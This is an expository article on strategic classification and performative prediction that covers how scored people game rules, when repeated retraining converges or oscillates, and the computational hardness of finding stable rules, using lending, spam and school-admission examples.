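# Metric updates and gaming: what performative prediction and strategic classification show

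## What do strategic classification and performative prediction model?

Strategic classification and performative prediction are two branches of machine-learning theory about predictions that change what they predict. Most machine learning relies on the assumption that the data a model is used on have the same statistical make-up as the data it was trained on. That assumption is safe enough for photographs of galaxies, but it often fails for people, who can find out how a bank or a school scores them and act on it. Strategic classification deals with these deliberate reactions. Performative prediction is broader and covers every way that using a predictive model changes later data, whether or not anyone intends it.

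Suppose a lender scores loan applicants from their financial records. Its past loans show that people with several open credit lines repay more often, so its rule gives points for credit lines. Some applicants learn this and open two or three extra accounts before they apply, which raises their scores but not their ability to repay. The lender is the scorer, meaning whoever deploys and updates the rule, and the applicants are the scored parties. The recorded facts that the rule uses are features. Opening accounts to raise the score is gaming, because it changes what the rule measures without changing the underlying quality. Paying off debts also raises an applicant's score, but it counts as improvement because it makes the applicant a safer borrower. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, draws the same distinction for students: switching schools to get a better class rank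 is gaming, but studying more is not.

### The published rule and the best response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this situation as a game. In its school admission example, the number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school. A school could use that number to select pupils until parents heard about it and filled their attics with books nobody reads, which they could do without lying or breaking any rule. Scorers often keep their rules secret to prevent such gaming, but Hardt and colleagues think this is a weak defence because details leak and outsiders can infer a good deal from the decisions. They ask instead how accurate a rule can be when everyone can read it.

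The game has two moves. First the scorer publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) any given set of features. Then each applicant, who has features x, looks at the rule and at the cost c(x, y) of turning x into some other features y, and picks whatever leaves the most after costs:

best response to f = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

The scorer wants to make correct decisions, and Hardt and colleagues judge correctness by the features the applicant had at the outset. A family that buys books can change the school's decision without changing which decision is correct. Every change of features therefore counts as gaming in this model.

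Going from rejected to accepted is worth 2 to the applicant (from −1 to +1), so nobody pays 2 or more for it. The scorer can set its cutoff with that limit in mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that children from homes with 11 or more shelves of books do well at the school, that the others do not, and that each extra shelf costs 0.5. If the school publishes a cutoff of 11, families with 8, 9 or 10 shelves buy the missing ones, and the school admits children who will not do well. If it publishes a cutoff of 14, a family with 11 shelves pays 1.5 to get in, while a family with 10 would have to pay the full 2 and so does not try. The school now admits only the children who will do well, and all of them, but families with 11, 12 or 13 shelves must buy up to three shelves of useless books to get in.

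This works because a shelf costs the same whoever buys it. Hardt and colleagues call costs separable when each state can be assigned a number and the cost of changing states is the difference between the new number and the old. For separable costs, they found an efficient algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best accuracy any published rule can reach. It essentially finds the right place for a cutoff. For general costs, they proved that even getting near the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. They also tested the approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using an estimated cost for each change a spammer might make. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the cost estimates were well off and there was only a little gaming.

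*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) had already applied the idea of having the scorer move first to email. In economics, a Stackelberg game is one in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds after seeing it. Here the email provider leads by choosing a spam filter, and the senders, modeled as one player, follow by rewriting their messages. Many earlier studies had assumed an opponent who gains exactly what the filter loses, and some had assumed one who must choose without seeing the filter. Spammers fit neither description, because they want to make money, which is not quite the same as wanting the filter to fail, and they can probe the filter before they write.

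Brückner and Scheffer trained email filters on the oldest messages in four collections and tested them on the later ones. On three collections, filters designed to anticipate how senders would react did better than ordinary filters. On the fourth, which spanned only a few months, most methods performed about equally well, which they attributed to the emails changing little in that time. Real senders wrote all of these messages, so the test is harder than one with simulated gaming, but email also changes over the years for reasons unrelated to filters.

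### How far a feature moves

A yes-or-no rule produces abrupt differences in behaviour, because applicants just short of the cutoff change enough to pass it and those far below don't change at all. Many scores are graded, however, and every extra point is worth something, as when a better credit score brings a slightly lower interest rate. The best response is then smoother, and with one standard cost function it can be written as a one-line formula.

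Let the score be linear, so that one feature x with weight θ contributes θx, and let the applicant value the score at face value. Moving the feature from x to x′ costs (x′ − x)²/(2ε). The number ε (epsilon) is a measure of how cheap change is, and a large ε means cheap gaming. The applicant chooses x′ to maximise

θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2ε)

One more unit of the feature always earns θ. Its cost grows with the distance already covered, at the rate (x′ − x)/ε. The applicant keeps going until the two are equal, θ = (x′ − x)/ε, which gives

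x′ = x + εθ

So the feature moves by ε times its weight. With ε = 2 and a weight of 0.5, the shift is 1, and the lender sees a value of 4 for an applicant whose true value is 3. The applicant's score rises by 0.5 and the change costs 0.25, for a net gain of 0.25. Moving the feature twice as far would raise the score by 1 but also cost 1, leaving no gain. If the lender doubles the weight to 1, the shift doubles to 2, so scored parties move a feature further when the scorer relies on it more.

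With several features, each one moves by ε times its own weight. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, built a credit-scoring simulator on this formula, using real records of 18,357 borrowers. They let applicants change three of ten features: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real-estate loans. The other seven, including age, stayed fixed. The score measures the risk of default, which applicants want to lower, so the shift is −εθ. Brückner and Scheffer had already arrived at the same form. They penalised senders for the squared distance between the old message and the new one. When senders simply want the lowest possible spam score, every message shifts by a fixed negative multiple of the filter's weights.

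Every applicant in this example faces the same ε, so they all move the same distance and their ranking stays the same. Everybody looks one unit better than they are, and a lender who knew ε could subtract it. In a real population, some people can change their records more easily than others. The ranking is then wrong too, and subtracting the same amount from everyone would not fix it.

The model assumes that applicants know the rule exactly and calculate without error, and usually that the scorer knows their costs. Podimata notes that people do adapt to scoring rules but seldom have full information about them. Researchers have proposed several models of partly informed applicants, but none has become standard.

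### When the rule changes the data

Perdomo and colleagues left out costs and motives and modeled only their effect on the data. Let θ now stand for the whole rule, with all its weights. Deploying θ produces a population of cases, each with its features and outcome, which they write as D(θ). The function D, from rules to data, is called the distribution map. It does not change over time, so if the lender deploys the same rule in two different years, the same data appear both times, whatever rules it tried in between. The scorer generally does not know the map and sees only the data that its own past rules have produced.

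To say how well a rule does, one needs a loss, a penalty for the error on a single case, such as the squared gap between prediction and outcome. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of rule θ on data D. The rest of the vocabulary follows, with "argmin" short for "the θ that minimises":

| Term | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Performative risk | PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)) | The average loss of a rule on the data that the rule itself brings about. |
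| Retraining | θₜ₊₁ = argmin Risk(θ, D(θₜ)) | The scorer fits the next rule to the data that appeared under the last one. |
| Stable point | θₛ = argmin Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) | The rule is the best fit to its own data, so retraining returns the same rule. |
| Performative optimum | θₒ = argmin Risk(θ, D(θ)) | No other rule has a lower loss once the scored parties have responded to it. |

Perdomo and colleagues call the exact form of retraining repeated risk minimization. The last two rows look nearly alike, but they differ in whether the data stay fixed. To check for stability, a scorer holds the present data fixed and asks whether another rule would fit them better. To find the optimum, it would have to let the data change with every candidate rule. The scorer can easily check stability by collecting current data, refitting, and seeing whether the same rule comes back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner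 (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that the scorer generally can't learn from current data how an untried rule would fare after deployment. They compare a stable point to an echo chamber, in which nothing one hears contradicts what one already believes.

A small example from Perdomo and colleagues illustrates this numerically. They use a biased coin, but a loan is easier to follow. An applicant has either a good record (x = 1) or a poor one (x = −1), and the lender predicts a chance of repayment of ½ + θx. The true chance is ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ measures the effect of the record itself, and ε measures the effect of the prediction on the outcome. The prediction might affect repayment because a favourable score brings a lower interest rate, which makes the loan easier to repay. Nobody is gaming the score. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2.

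A lender that learned from data gathered before any scoring would fit θ = 0.2. Under that rule, good records get better terms, and the best fit to the new data becomes 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. Further retraining gives 0.248, then 0.2496, and approaches 0.25, where retraining no longer changes the weight (0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25). This is the stable point, given in general by μ/(1 − ε). Retraining converges in this example, but not in every case. The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. It overstates how much the record matters but has a lower loss than the stable point, because the exaggerated scores push borrowers further apart and make repayment easier to predict.

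### One model inside the other

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction in which applicants' best responses determine the distribution map. Before there is any rule, each applicant has features x and an outcome y. Under rule θ, each applicant's x changes to their best response to θ, while y stays the same. The resulting distribution of features and outcomes is D(θ). The scorer moves first and anticipates these responses, so it seeks the performative optimum, which is the rule with the lowest loss after applicants respond.

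Under quadratic costs, the ε in the cost formula also serves as the sensitivity of the distribution map. Perdomo and colleagues define sensitivity as the most the data can shift per unit change in the rule, where the shift is the average distance the cases would have to move to turn one population into the other. Rule θ moves a feature by εθ and rule θ′ moves it by εθ′, so the two populations are at most ε times the difference between the rules apart. A larger ε therefore makes gaming easier and the data more sensitive to the rule. With ε = 2, raising a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the feature by a further 0.2.

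Performative prediction, the wider model, mainly adds that outcomes can change along with features. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction helps make itself true. A video platform that predicts a visitor will like a clip shows it prominently, which makes a click more likely. Traffic forecasts tend to have the opposite effect, because drivers crowd onto the road that was forecast to be empty. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the traffic case to argue that the subject is more than a new name for Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The drivers are trying to get home, not to influence the forecast.

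Sometimes the scorer wants the prediction to change the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give those pupils extra help. If the help works, the prediction turns out wrong, as the district hoped, and anyone who judges the model by its accuracy will count that success as an error. They also separate two effects in the bank example. The influence of the interest rate is easier to handle, since the bank could make its prediction conditional on the rate it intends to charge. Applicants who rearrange their finances in response to the rule are harder to deal with, because they break the correlations the rule relies on.

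A distribution map is general enough to represent gaming, improvement and side effects, but it does not distinguish between them. If the average applicant next year has more credit lines, D(θ) reflects that change and, in time, the repayments that go with it, but the scorer has to work out why the change happened.

Economists faced the basic problem long before machine learning did. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the behaviour it predicts and so defeats itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in the same year, answered that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast comes true even after publication. The stable point in performative prediction descends from that result. Goodhart's law began as a remark about policy, that a statistical regularity "will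 tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, gave a reason: the parameters of an economic model depend on people's decision rules, which people revise when policy changes.

### What "race" means

Neither model, taken literally, describes a race between the scorer and the people being scored. In strategic classification, the scorer anticipates how applicants will respond and publishes one rule, and the game ends once they respond. In performative prediction, the scorer updates the rule repeatedly, but each new rule changes the data immediately and fully, regardless of earlier rules. Perdomo and colleagues note that people who maintain predictive models tend to see retraining as a "cat and mouse game of chasing a moving target",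 and propose treating it as a process that can stabilize.

In practice, both sides take time to adjust. A lender periodically refits its rule to applications that people wrote with the previous rule in mind. Applicants gradually learn what the current rule rewards, partly from advice that was accurate for the previous one. From here on, "race" means this pair of update processes, each reacting to the other's last change. How a race unfolds depends on how strongly each side reacts and how much of its adjustment each has finished when the other changes again.

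## When does repeated retraining settle, and when does it oscillate?

Whether retraining settles depends on how large a change to the rule each previous change leads to. With a single weight, if raising it by 1 shifts the data enough that the next retraining corrects it by ½, the corrections die out, but they never do if that correction is 1 or more. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this for rules with any number of weights, and most later work on retraining starts from their theorem.

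### A lender that overshoots

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A lender gives weight θ to the number of open credit lines. If nobody games the score, the weight that best fits the data is 1. As the weight goes up, more applicants open accounts they don't need, and the number of accounts reveals less about who will repay. Suppose that the best-fitting weight, once applicants have responded, is

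1 − bθ

Here θ is the weight the lender deployed, and b measures how strongly gaming pushes the best-fitting weight down. The lender starts by ignoring the feature (θ = 0) and then retrains repeatedly.

| b | Successive weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875, … | settles at 0.667 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … | cycles for ever |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625, 3.4375, … | swings ever wider |
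| −0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375, … | climbs towards 2 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, … | climbs without limit |

With b = 0.5, the lender first trains on honest records and gives the feature a weight of 1. Deploying that weight causes so much gaming that the next retraining lowers it to 0.5. Applicants then game the feature less, so the following retraining raises the weight to 0.75. The lender overshoots each time, but by half as much as the time before.

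The stable point solves θ = 1 − bθ, which gives 1/(1 + b). Each refit multiplies the distance from that point by −b. Because of the minus sign, the weight jumps from one side of the stable point to the other, and the size of b decides whether the jumps shrink. At b = 1 there is still a stable point, at 0.5, and a lender that happened to deploy exactly 0.5 would stay there. From any other start it cycles. At b = 1.5 the stable point is 0.4 and retraining moves away from it. (The straight-line formula can't be right for weights far outside the usual range, and the next section deals with what happens above the threshold.)

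A negative b describes self-fulfilling feedback, where relying on a feature makes it more predictive. In the earlier loan example, a good score had this effect by bringing better terms and so better repayment. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by a positive number, so the weight approaches that point from one side or moves away in one direction, without alternating. At b = −1 there is no stable point, since no number equals itself plus 1. A scorer could check a log of past weights for these patterns. Zigzags suggest that relying on the feature makes it less predictive, while a steady drift suggests that it makes the feature more predictive. The distinction is less clear when there are many weights.

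*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives a traffic example with the same arithmetic. Rain adds w minutes to a trip. Some drivers stay off the road when a delay is forecast, which shortens the delay by ε minutes for every minute forecast. The best-fitting forecast is therefore w minus ε times the last forecast. With w = 20 and ε = 0.5, the forecasts are 0, 20, 10, 15 and so on, approaching 13.3 minutes.

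### The convergence theorem

The general theorem needs three conditions, each with its own constant.

The first is that the distribution map has a finite sensitivity ε, so a small enough change in the rule moves the cases only a little on average.

The second condition is strong convexity. On any fixed data, the loss as a function of the rule must curve upwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least γ. A rule at distance d from the best one then has an average loss at least γd²/2 higher. A loss that changes linearly with the rule fails this condition, and so does one that is flat around its minimum.

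The third is joint smoothness, with constant β. The slope of the loss at a given rule shows which way to change the rule to reduce the loss, and how quickly the loss would fall. Joint smoothness means that this slope changes by at most β when either the rule or a case moves by one unit. The proof relies on the bound for cases, and the version of the theorem in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner assumes only that bound.

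Write G(θ) for the rule that best fits the data D(θ), so that retraining means replacing θ with G(θ) over and over. The theorem states that if ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable point θₛ, retraining converges to it from any starting rule, and after t refits

‖θₜ − θₛ‖ ≤ ρᵗ ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖, where ρ = εβ/γ

The double bars stand for distance. The contraction factor ρ is below 1 exactly when ε is below γ/β, and the remaining distance then shrinks at least geometrically. Cutting the distance to a thousandth of its initial value takes at most 10 refits if ρ is 0.5, 66 if it is 0.9 and 688 if it is 0.99. A lender that retrains every quarter could need more than sixteen years when ρ is 0.9, so a guarantee of convergence may be of little practical use when ρ is close to 1.

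In the credit-line example, suppose the lender fits its weight by squared error to a single number that equals 1 − bθ. The constants β and γ are then equal, and the sensitivity and ρ are both |b|. Because the theorem doesn't use the sign of b, it gives the same guarantee for b = 0.5 and b = −0.5, although the path zigzags only for b = 0.5.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that changing units does not help meet the threshold. If the lender doubles the scale on which it expresses its weights, ε halves because each unit of weight now has less effect. But the slope's response to the data also halves and the curvature falls to a quarter, so ρ does not change.

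### Why the proof works

Suppose the lender could deploy either rule θ or rule φ. Each rule produces its own data, D(θ) or D(φ), and refitting to that data gives the rule that fits it best, G(θ) or G(φ). The proof has to show that G(θ) and G(φ) are closer together than θ and φ.

The rule G(φ) minimizes the average loss on the data D(φ), so the average slope of the loss there is zero. If the data change to D(θ) while the rule stays at G(φ), the cases move by at most ε‖θ − φ‖ on average, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at most β. The average slope at G(φ) is therefore at most εβ‖θ − φ‖ in size. If it isn't zero, refitting on D(θ) moves the rule away from G(φ) to G(θ).

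The curvature limits how far apart they can get. On the data D(θ), the bottom of the bowl is at G(θ). In a bowl with curvature of at least γ, the slope at distance d from the bottom is at least γd. So the slope at G(φ) is at least γ times the distance between the two refits. Putting the two bounds together gives

γ ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ ‖θ − φ‖

Divide by γ, and the result is that a refit multiplies the distance between any two rules by at most ρ. (If the best rule sits at the edge of the permitted range, its slope need not be zero, but an inequality takes over that role and the argument still holds.)

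When ρ is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about maps that shrink distances, implies that repeated retraining converges to a single rule. If the first refit moves the rule by a distance of 1, the second moves it by at most ρ, the third by at most ρ², and so on, so the total distance is at most 1/(1 − ρ). Because this total is finite, the rules converge to a limit, which retraining leaves unchanged. There cannot be two such limits, because a refit would have to move them closer together while leaving both in place.

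### What goes wrong without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that no condition is superfluous. If any one of them fails, there are problems on which retraining never settles.

Retraining can oscillate when the outcome is too sensitive to the prediction. Suppose a scorer predicts a number between 0 and 1 under squared error, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is ½ or more and 1 if it is less. Retraining then gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. No finite ε bounds this sensitivity, because the tiniest change of prediction around ½ can move the outcome by a full unit. There is also no stable point, because no prediction matches the outcome it produces. Grunberg and Modigliani required the outcome to vary continuously with the forecast, which rules out this case.

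Retraining can diverge even when the sensitivity is finite. In another of their examples, the loss is again squared error and the outcome is 1 + εθ, which is the self-fulfilling case of the credit-line formula. Retraining diverges for every ε above 1, and at ε = 1 no stable point exists.

The more surprising example has a loss with no curvature. The rule is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome y equals εθ, and the loss is βyθ, a straight line in θ. If y is even slightly positive, the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, which moves the lowest loss to θ = 1. Retraining therefore alternates between 1 and −1 from any start except 0, the stable point. Even if ε were one millionth, this would still happen, because a straight-line loss is lowest at one of the two extremes unless y is exactly 0. In ordinary machine learning, convexity is enough to find a best rule and strong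 convexity only speeds up the search, but under retraining, strong convexity can determine whether the process settles at all.

One example without smoothness uses a loss with a kink, like those used in support vector machines, plus a mild penalty that adds curvature. If the kinked part is weighted heavily enough, retraining alternates forever between 2 and −1/(2ε), or 2 and −5 when ε = 0.1. A smaller ε makes the swings wider in this example.

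Guaranteeing that a stable point exists takes weaker conditions than guaranteeing that retraining reaches it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one exists whenever the set of permitted rules is closed and bounded, the loss is continuous and convex, and ε is finite. The credit-line example at b = 1 meets these conditions if the weight must stay between 0 and 1, but retraining still cycles around the stable point.

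The curvature condition is also the one modern systems are most likely to break, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two lines of work on this problem. Li and Wai dropped convexity and proved that stochastic gradient methods still reach a rule where the slope of the loss is nearly zero on the data that rule produces. This is weaker than stability, since another rule might fit the same data better. Mofakhami and co-authors placed the conditions on the predictions instead of the weights. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it is not convex in the network's weights, so their result can apply to neural networks, though they had to measure the shift in the data differently for the proof to work.

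### Getting below the threshold

A scorer whose retraining oscillates has some room to lower ρ. It can penalise large weights, which adds curvature to the loss. Perdomo and colleagues suggest this for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. In the credit-line example with b = 1.5, plain retraining swings wider each round. If the loss is half the squared error and the lender adds a penalty of θ²/2, each refit gives (1 − 1.5θ)/2, half its former value. This lowers ρ from 1.5 to 0.75, and retraining settles at about 0.29. The stable point without the penalty was 0.4, so the lender stops the swings by relying on the feature less than its data would justify.

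Retraining can also settle if it keeps old data. Exact *repeated risk minimization* uses only the latest round's data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that the known convergence bounds for this practice are tight, and that methods which also use data from earlier rounds converge on a wider class of problems. In the credit-line example at b = 1, suppose the lender fits each new weight to the last two rounds, pooled in equal parts. The weights go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.56, 0.41 and on towards 0.5, whereas plain retraining would cycle. Pooling two rounds works in this example for any b between 0 and 2. It doesn't help in the self-fulfilling case at b = −1, because averaging works by cancelling swings in opposite directions, and that case has none.

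Sometimes part of the data doesn't respond to the rule. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that ρ then shrinks in proportion to the share that does respond. If ρ would be 1.5 with all the data responding, it falls to 0.9 when 40% never responds. A later section covers people who respond gradually.

### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on their credit simulator, where applicants adjust three features by the best-response formula. The lender predicted the probability of default using logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights to guarantee the curvature. The lender refitted the model on the whole population each time, so there was no sampling error. About 45% of the borrowers had defaulted.

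They ran the loop at ε = 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining settled within a few rounds at small values and diverged when ε was too large. The value that failed must have been 1,000, because Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used the same simulator at ε = 100 and found the stable point by retraining until the model converged. In a simplified version with only two features, both open to gaming, retraining settled close to the performative optimum at ε = 25 and oscillated at ε = 100.

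The theorem's condition held only at ε = 0.01. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the constants on the original data as γ = 0.054 and β = 4.72, which puts the threshold for ε at about 0.011. At ε = 100, ρ is roughly 8,700, but retraining still converged. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence, but it was far from necessary in this simulation.

The theorem also covers very little gaming. Perdomo and colleagues scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, so at ε = 0.01 a weight of 1 moves a feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation, which a lender would hardly notice. Anyone relying on the theorem here would have to show that applicants barely react.

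Part of the gap probably arises because the theorem's constants describe the worst case. The logistic loss flattens out for extreme scores, so γ includes only the curvature from the penalty, even though the loss itself adds a good deal more for ordinary scores. The theorem also covers data that shift in the most harmful direction, while these applicants could change only three features in one predictable way. The counterexamples show only that the threshold can't be raised for all problems at once, so retraining may still settle for a particular scorer above it.

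The simulation is better evidence about the theorem than about real lending. Its gaming followed the formula exactly, and everyone responded in full before the next refit, so it doesn't show whether real lenders' retraining would settle or oscillate.

### Smaller steps

Many scorers don't refit from scratch. They start from the rule in use and adjust it a little in the direction that reduces the loss on current data. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated gradient descent. If η is the step size, the update is

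θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (average slope of the loss at θₜ, on the data D(θₜ))

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining by gradient steps converges to the same stable point as full refits, but only under a stricter limit on ε, which approaches γ/(β + γ) for very small steps. They left open whether the stricter limit was necessary or came from their method of proof. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that it was unnecessary. With a suitable step size, gradient steps converge geometrically whenever ε is below γ/β, just as full refits do. When ε is at or above γ/β, gradient steps fail on some problems whatever the step size.

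This works even though each step follows the slope on data that the next deployment will change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why with an argument from Drusvyatskiy and Xiao. If the scorer could compute the slope on the data that the stable point produces, following that slope would lead it to the stable point. The slope it actually computes differs from this ideal slope by at most εβ times the rule's distance from the stable point, while the ideal slope is at least γ times that distance. When ε is below γ/β, the error is smaller than the ideal slope, so the step points less than 90 degrees away from the ideal direction. The error also shrinks as the rule gets closer to the stable point.

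The failures that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues construct above the threshold are all self-fulfilling. In the credit-line example, with half the squared error as the loss, a gradient step moves the weight a share η of the way to its full refit, which multiplies the distance from the stable point by 1 − η(1 + b). With b = 1.5 and η = 0.2 the multiplier is 0.5, and the weights go 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and on to 0.4, although full refits diverged on the same problem. In the self-fulfilling case, with b = −1.5, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5η, which is above 1 for every positive step, so small steps only slow the divergence. The threshold γ/β is sharp as a guarantee for all problems, but small steps can settle well above it when gaming makes a feature less useful the more the rule relies on it, as with b = 1.5.

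In the credit simulation, gradient steps behaved much like full refits, converging for small ε and diverging for large ε. They needed many more rounds, as expected when each round makes only one small adjustment.

### Deploying after every case, or waiting

All of this assumes that the scorer sees the whole population after each deployment. A real lender sees one application at a time. After each one, it can deploy an updated rule immediately or update the rule privately while collecting more data under the old one. Only deployment changes the data that come next. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied two schedules built on stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model after each example.

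Under greedy deployment, the scorer adjusts the rule after each case and deploys it immediately. Under lazy deployment, the scorer still adjusts after each case but keeps the old rule in use until the end of a batch. Batches grow over time, with the one after the kth deployment containing about a constant times k^α cases, where the scorer chooses α. As batches get longer, the adjusted rule gets close to the best fit for the current data before it is deployed, so lazy deployment increasingly resembles full retraining.

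Both schedules converge when ε is below γ/β. With greedy deployment, the expected squared distance from the stable point falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments. This is the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on data that don't react to the model, but with γ − εβ replacing the curvature γ. As ε nears γ/β, this effective curvature approaches zero and convergence becomes very slow. With lazy deployment, the squared distance falls roughly as 1/k^α, so a larger α means fewer deployments but a longer wait before each one.

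The table shows how the requirements grow at these rates for a squared distance of 0.0001. It omits all constants, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| Schedule | Deployments | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

Greedy deployment makes the best use of each case, but lazy deployment with a high α comes close with far fewer changes of rule. Fewer changes help because releasing a model costs money and, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues add, each new rule also burdens the people who have to adapt to it. A later section covers the separate question of how many cases a scorer needs when new forms of gaming keep turning up.

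In the experiments, the better schedule depended on how strongly the data reacted. When the scorer estimated an average that rose with its own published estimate, greedy deployment did better if this effect was weak, and lazy deployment did better if it was strong. The credit simulator showed the same pattern, with greedy deployment ahead at ε = 0.001, inside the guaranteed range, and lazy deployment well ahead at ε = 100, far outside it. Longer batches helped further at ε = 100.

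Waiting longer between updates does not always help a scorer facing heavy gaming. Lazy deployment did well at ε = 100 on a problem where full retraining also converges, but it fails where full retraining fails. In the credit-line example at b = 1.5, a lender that waits until it has a nearly perfect fit to current data will swing ever wider, as in the table at the start. A lender that deploys every small adjustment, with steps that shrink over time, will converge to 0.4.

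## What happens when the response to the score is strong or abrupt?

Once ρ reaches 1, the convergence theorem no longer guarantees anything. For the lender with b = 1.5, full retraining produced ever wider swings, but smaller steps still led to the stable point, so the retraining method caused the failure. When the response is strong, though, there is probably no method that works in every case.

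### Finding a stable rule can be hard

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding an approximately stable rule is PPAD-complete even when ρ is barely above 1. A rule is approximately stable if, judging by the slope of the loss on the data it produces, no permitted change would lower the loss by more than a set tolerance. The result applies to any method of computing such a rule.

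PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists, but the proof that it exists gives no quick way to find it. The search is usually pictured as following a one-way path from its start through an enormous network, seeing only one junction at a time. Because the searcher begins at the start of the path, it must end somewhere, but reaching that end could take exponentially many steps. The best-known PPAD problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A PPAD-complete problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A fast general method for finding approximately stable rules would therefore make it possible to find Nash equilibria fast, which most computer scientists think is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

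A simple construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a hard problem of this kind: given a function T that turns each permitted rule into another, find a rule that T leaves unchanged. Then imagine a population in which the best-fitting rule, after the scorer deploys θ, is

G(θ) = 0.99 θ + 0.01 T(θ)

Retraining leaves a rule unchanged exactly when T does, so anyone who can find the stable point can solve the original problem. Yet the feedback is only slightly too strong. If T can stretch the distance between two rules fivefold, G stretches it by a factor of at most 0.99 + 0.05 = 1.04. But because G moves a rule only a hundredth as far as T does, the stable point must be found to a tolerance a hundred times smaller than the one for the original problem. The closer ρ is to 1, the smaller the tolerance at which the problem becomes hard.

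The sharpest version of the result by Anagnostides and colleagues uses a quadratic loss, data that shift linearly with the rule, and weights confined between 0 and 1. Finding the stable rule is then already hard when ρ exceeds 1 by the tolerance divided by about 0.0147. For a tolerance of 0.001, that is a ρ of about 1.07. If the weights could take any value, finding the stable rule would mean solving a set of linear equations, which computers do quickly. The limits on the weights make the problem hard because solving it requires working out which weights end up at 0 or 1.

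The results above concern computing time for a scorer who knows how the population responds, which a real scorer does not. Anagnostides and colleagues also considered a scorer that can learn only by deploying a rule and refitting. On some problems with ρ just above 1, the number of deployments this scorer needs grows exponentially with the number of weights. This bound doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

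PPAD-completeness describes the worst case, however, so a typical problem need not be hard. Stable points still exist under the mild conditions of the previous section. A lender with a single weight and a continuous response can find one by repeatedly halving the search range. If refitting at 0.2 gives a higher weight and refitting at 0.6 gives a lower one, there is a stable point in between, and trying 0.4 halves the range. In the credit simulator, retraining settled even though ρ was in the thousands. There is also a fast general algorithm for cases where ρ exceeds 1 by at most about the fourth power of the tolerance.

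The hard populations don't look much like gaming. In the construction above, the response is self-fulfilling, because the next best fit reproduces nearly all of the old rule. Gaming usually has the opposite effect, and small steps can then be enough to reach a stable rule. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether stable rules are hard to find in ordinary strategic classification, and suspect that they may be easier to find there. They proved that the problem is PPAD-hard in a variant where the scorer also sets the cost of gaming, for example through audits and penalties.

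Anagnostides and colleagues' result on the performative optimum does apply to ordinary strategic classification. Finding the most accurate published rule was already known to be NP-hard, so a scorer might settle for local search. It would change the decision for one type of applicant at a time, keep each change that improves accuracy after gaming, and stop when no single change helps. The search must end, because accuracy only rises and there are finitely many rules, but it could take exponentially many changes. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding such an end point by any method is at least as hard as every problem in PLS, the class of local search problems of this kind. A scorer that settles for a rule no single change can improve may therefore still have no fast way to find one.

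### Hard cutoffs and perfect gamers

The hardness result assumes that a small change in the rule shifts the data only a little. This assumption fails when the rule only accepts or rejects applicants and they calculate their best response perfectly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) point out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that such applicants cluster exactly at the cutoff and leave a gap just below it.

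In an invented example, a school's applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an applicant with a true score of x has an x% chance of being qualified. Without gaming, the best cutoff is 50. Applicants who game can add points to their scores, and getting in is worth the effort of adding up to 10. After each round, the school picks the whole-number cutoff that would have made the fewest mistakes on the latest data.

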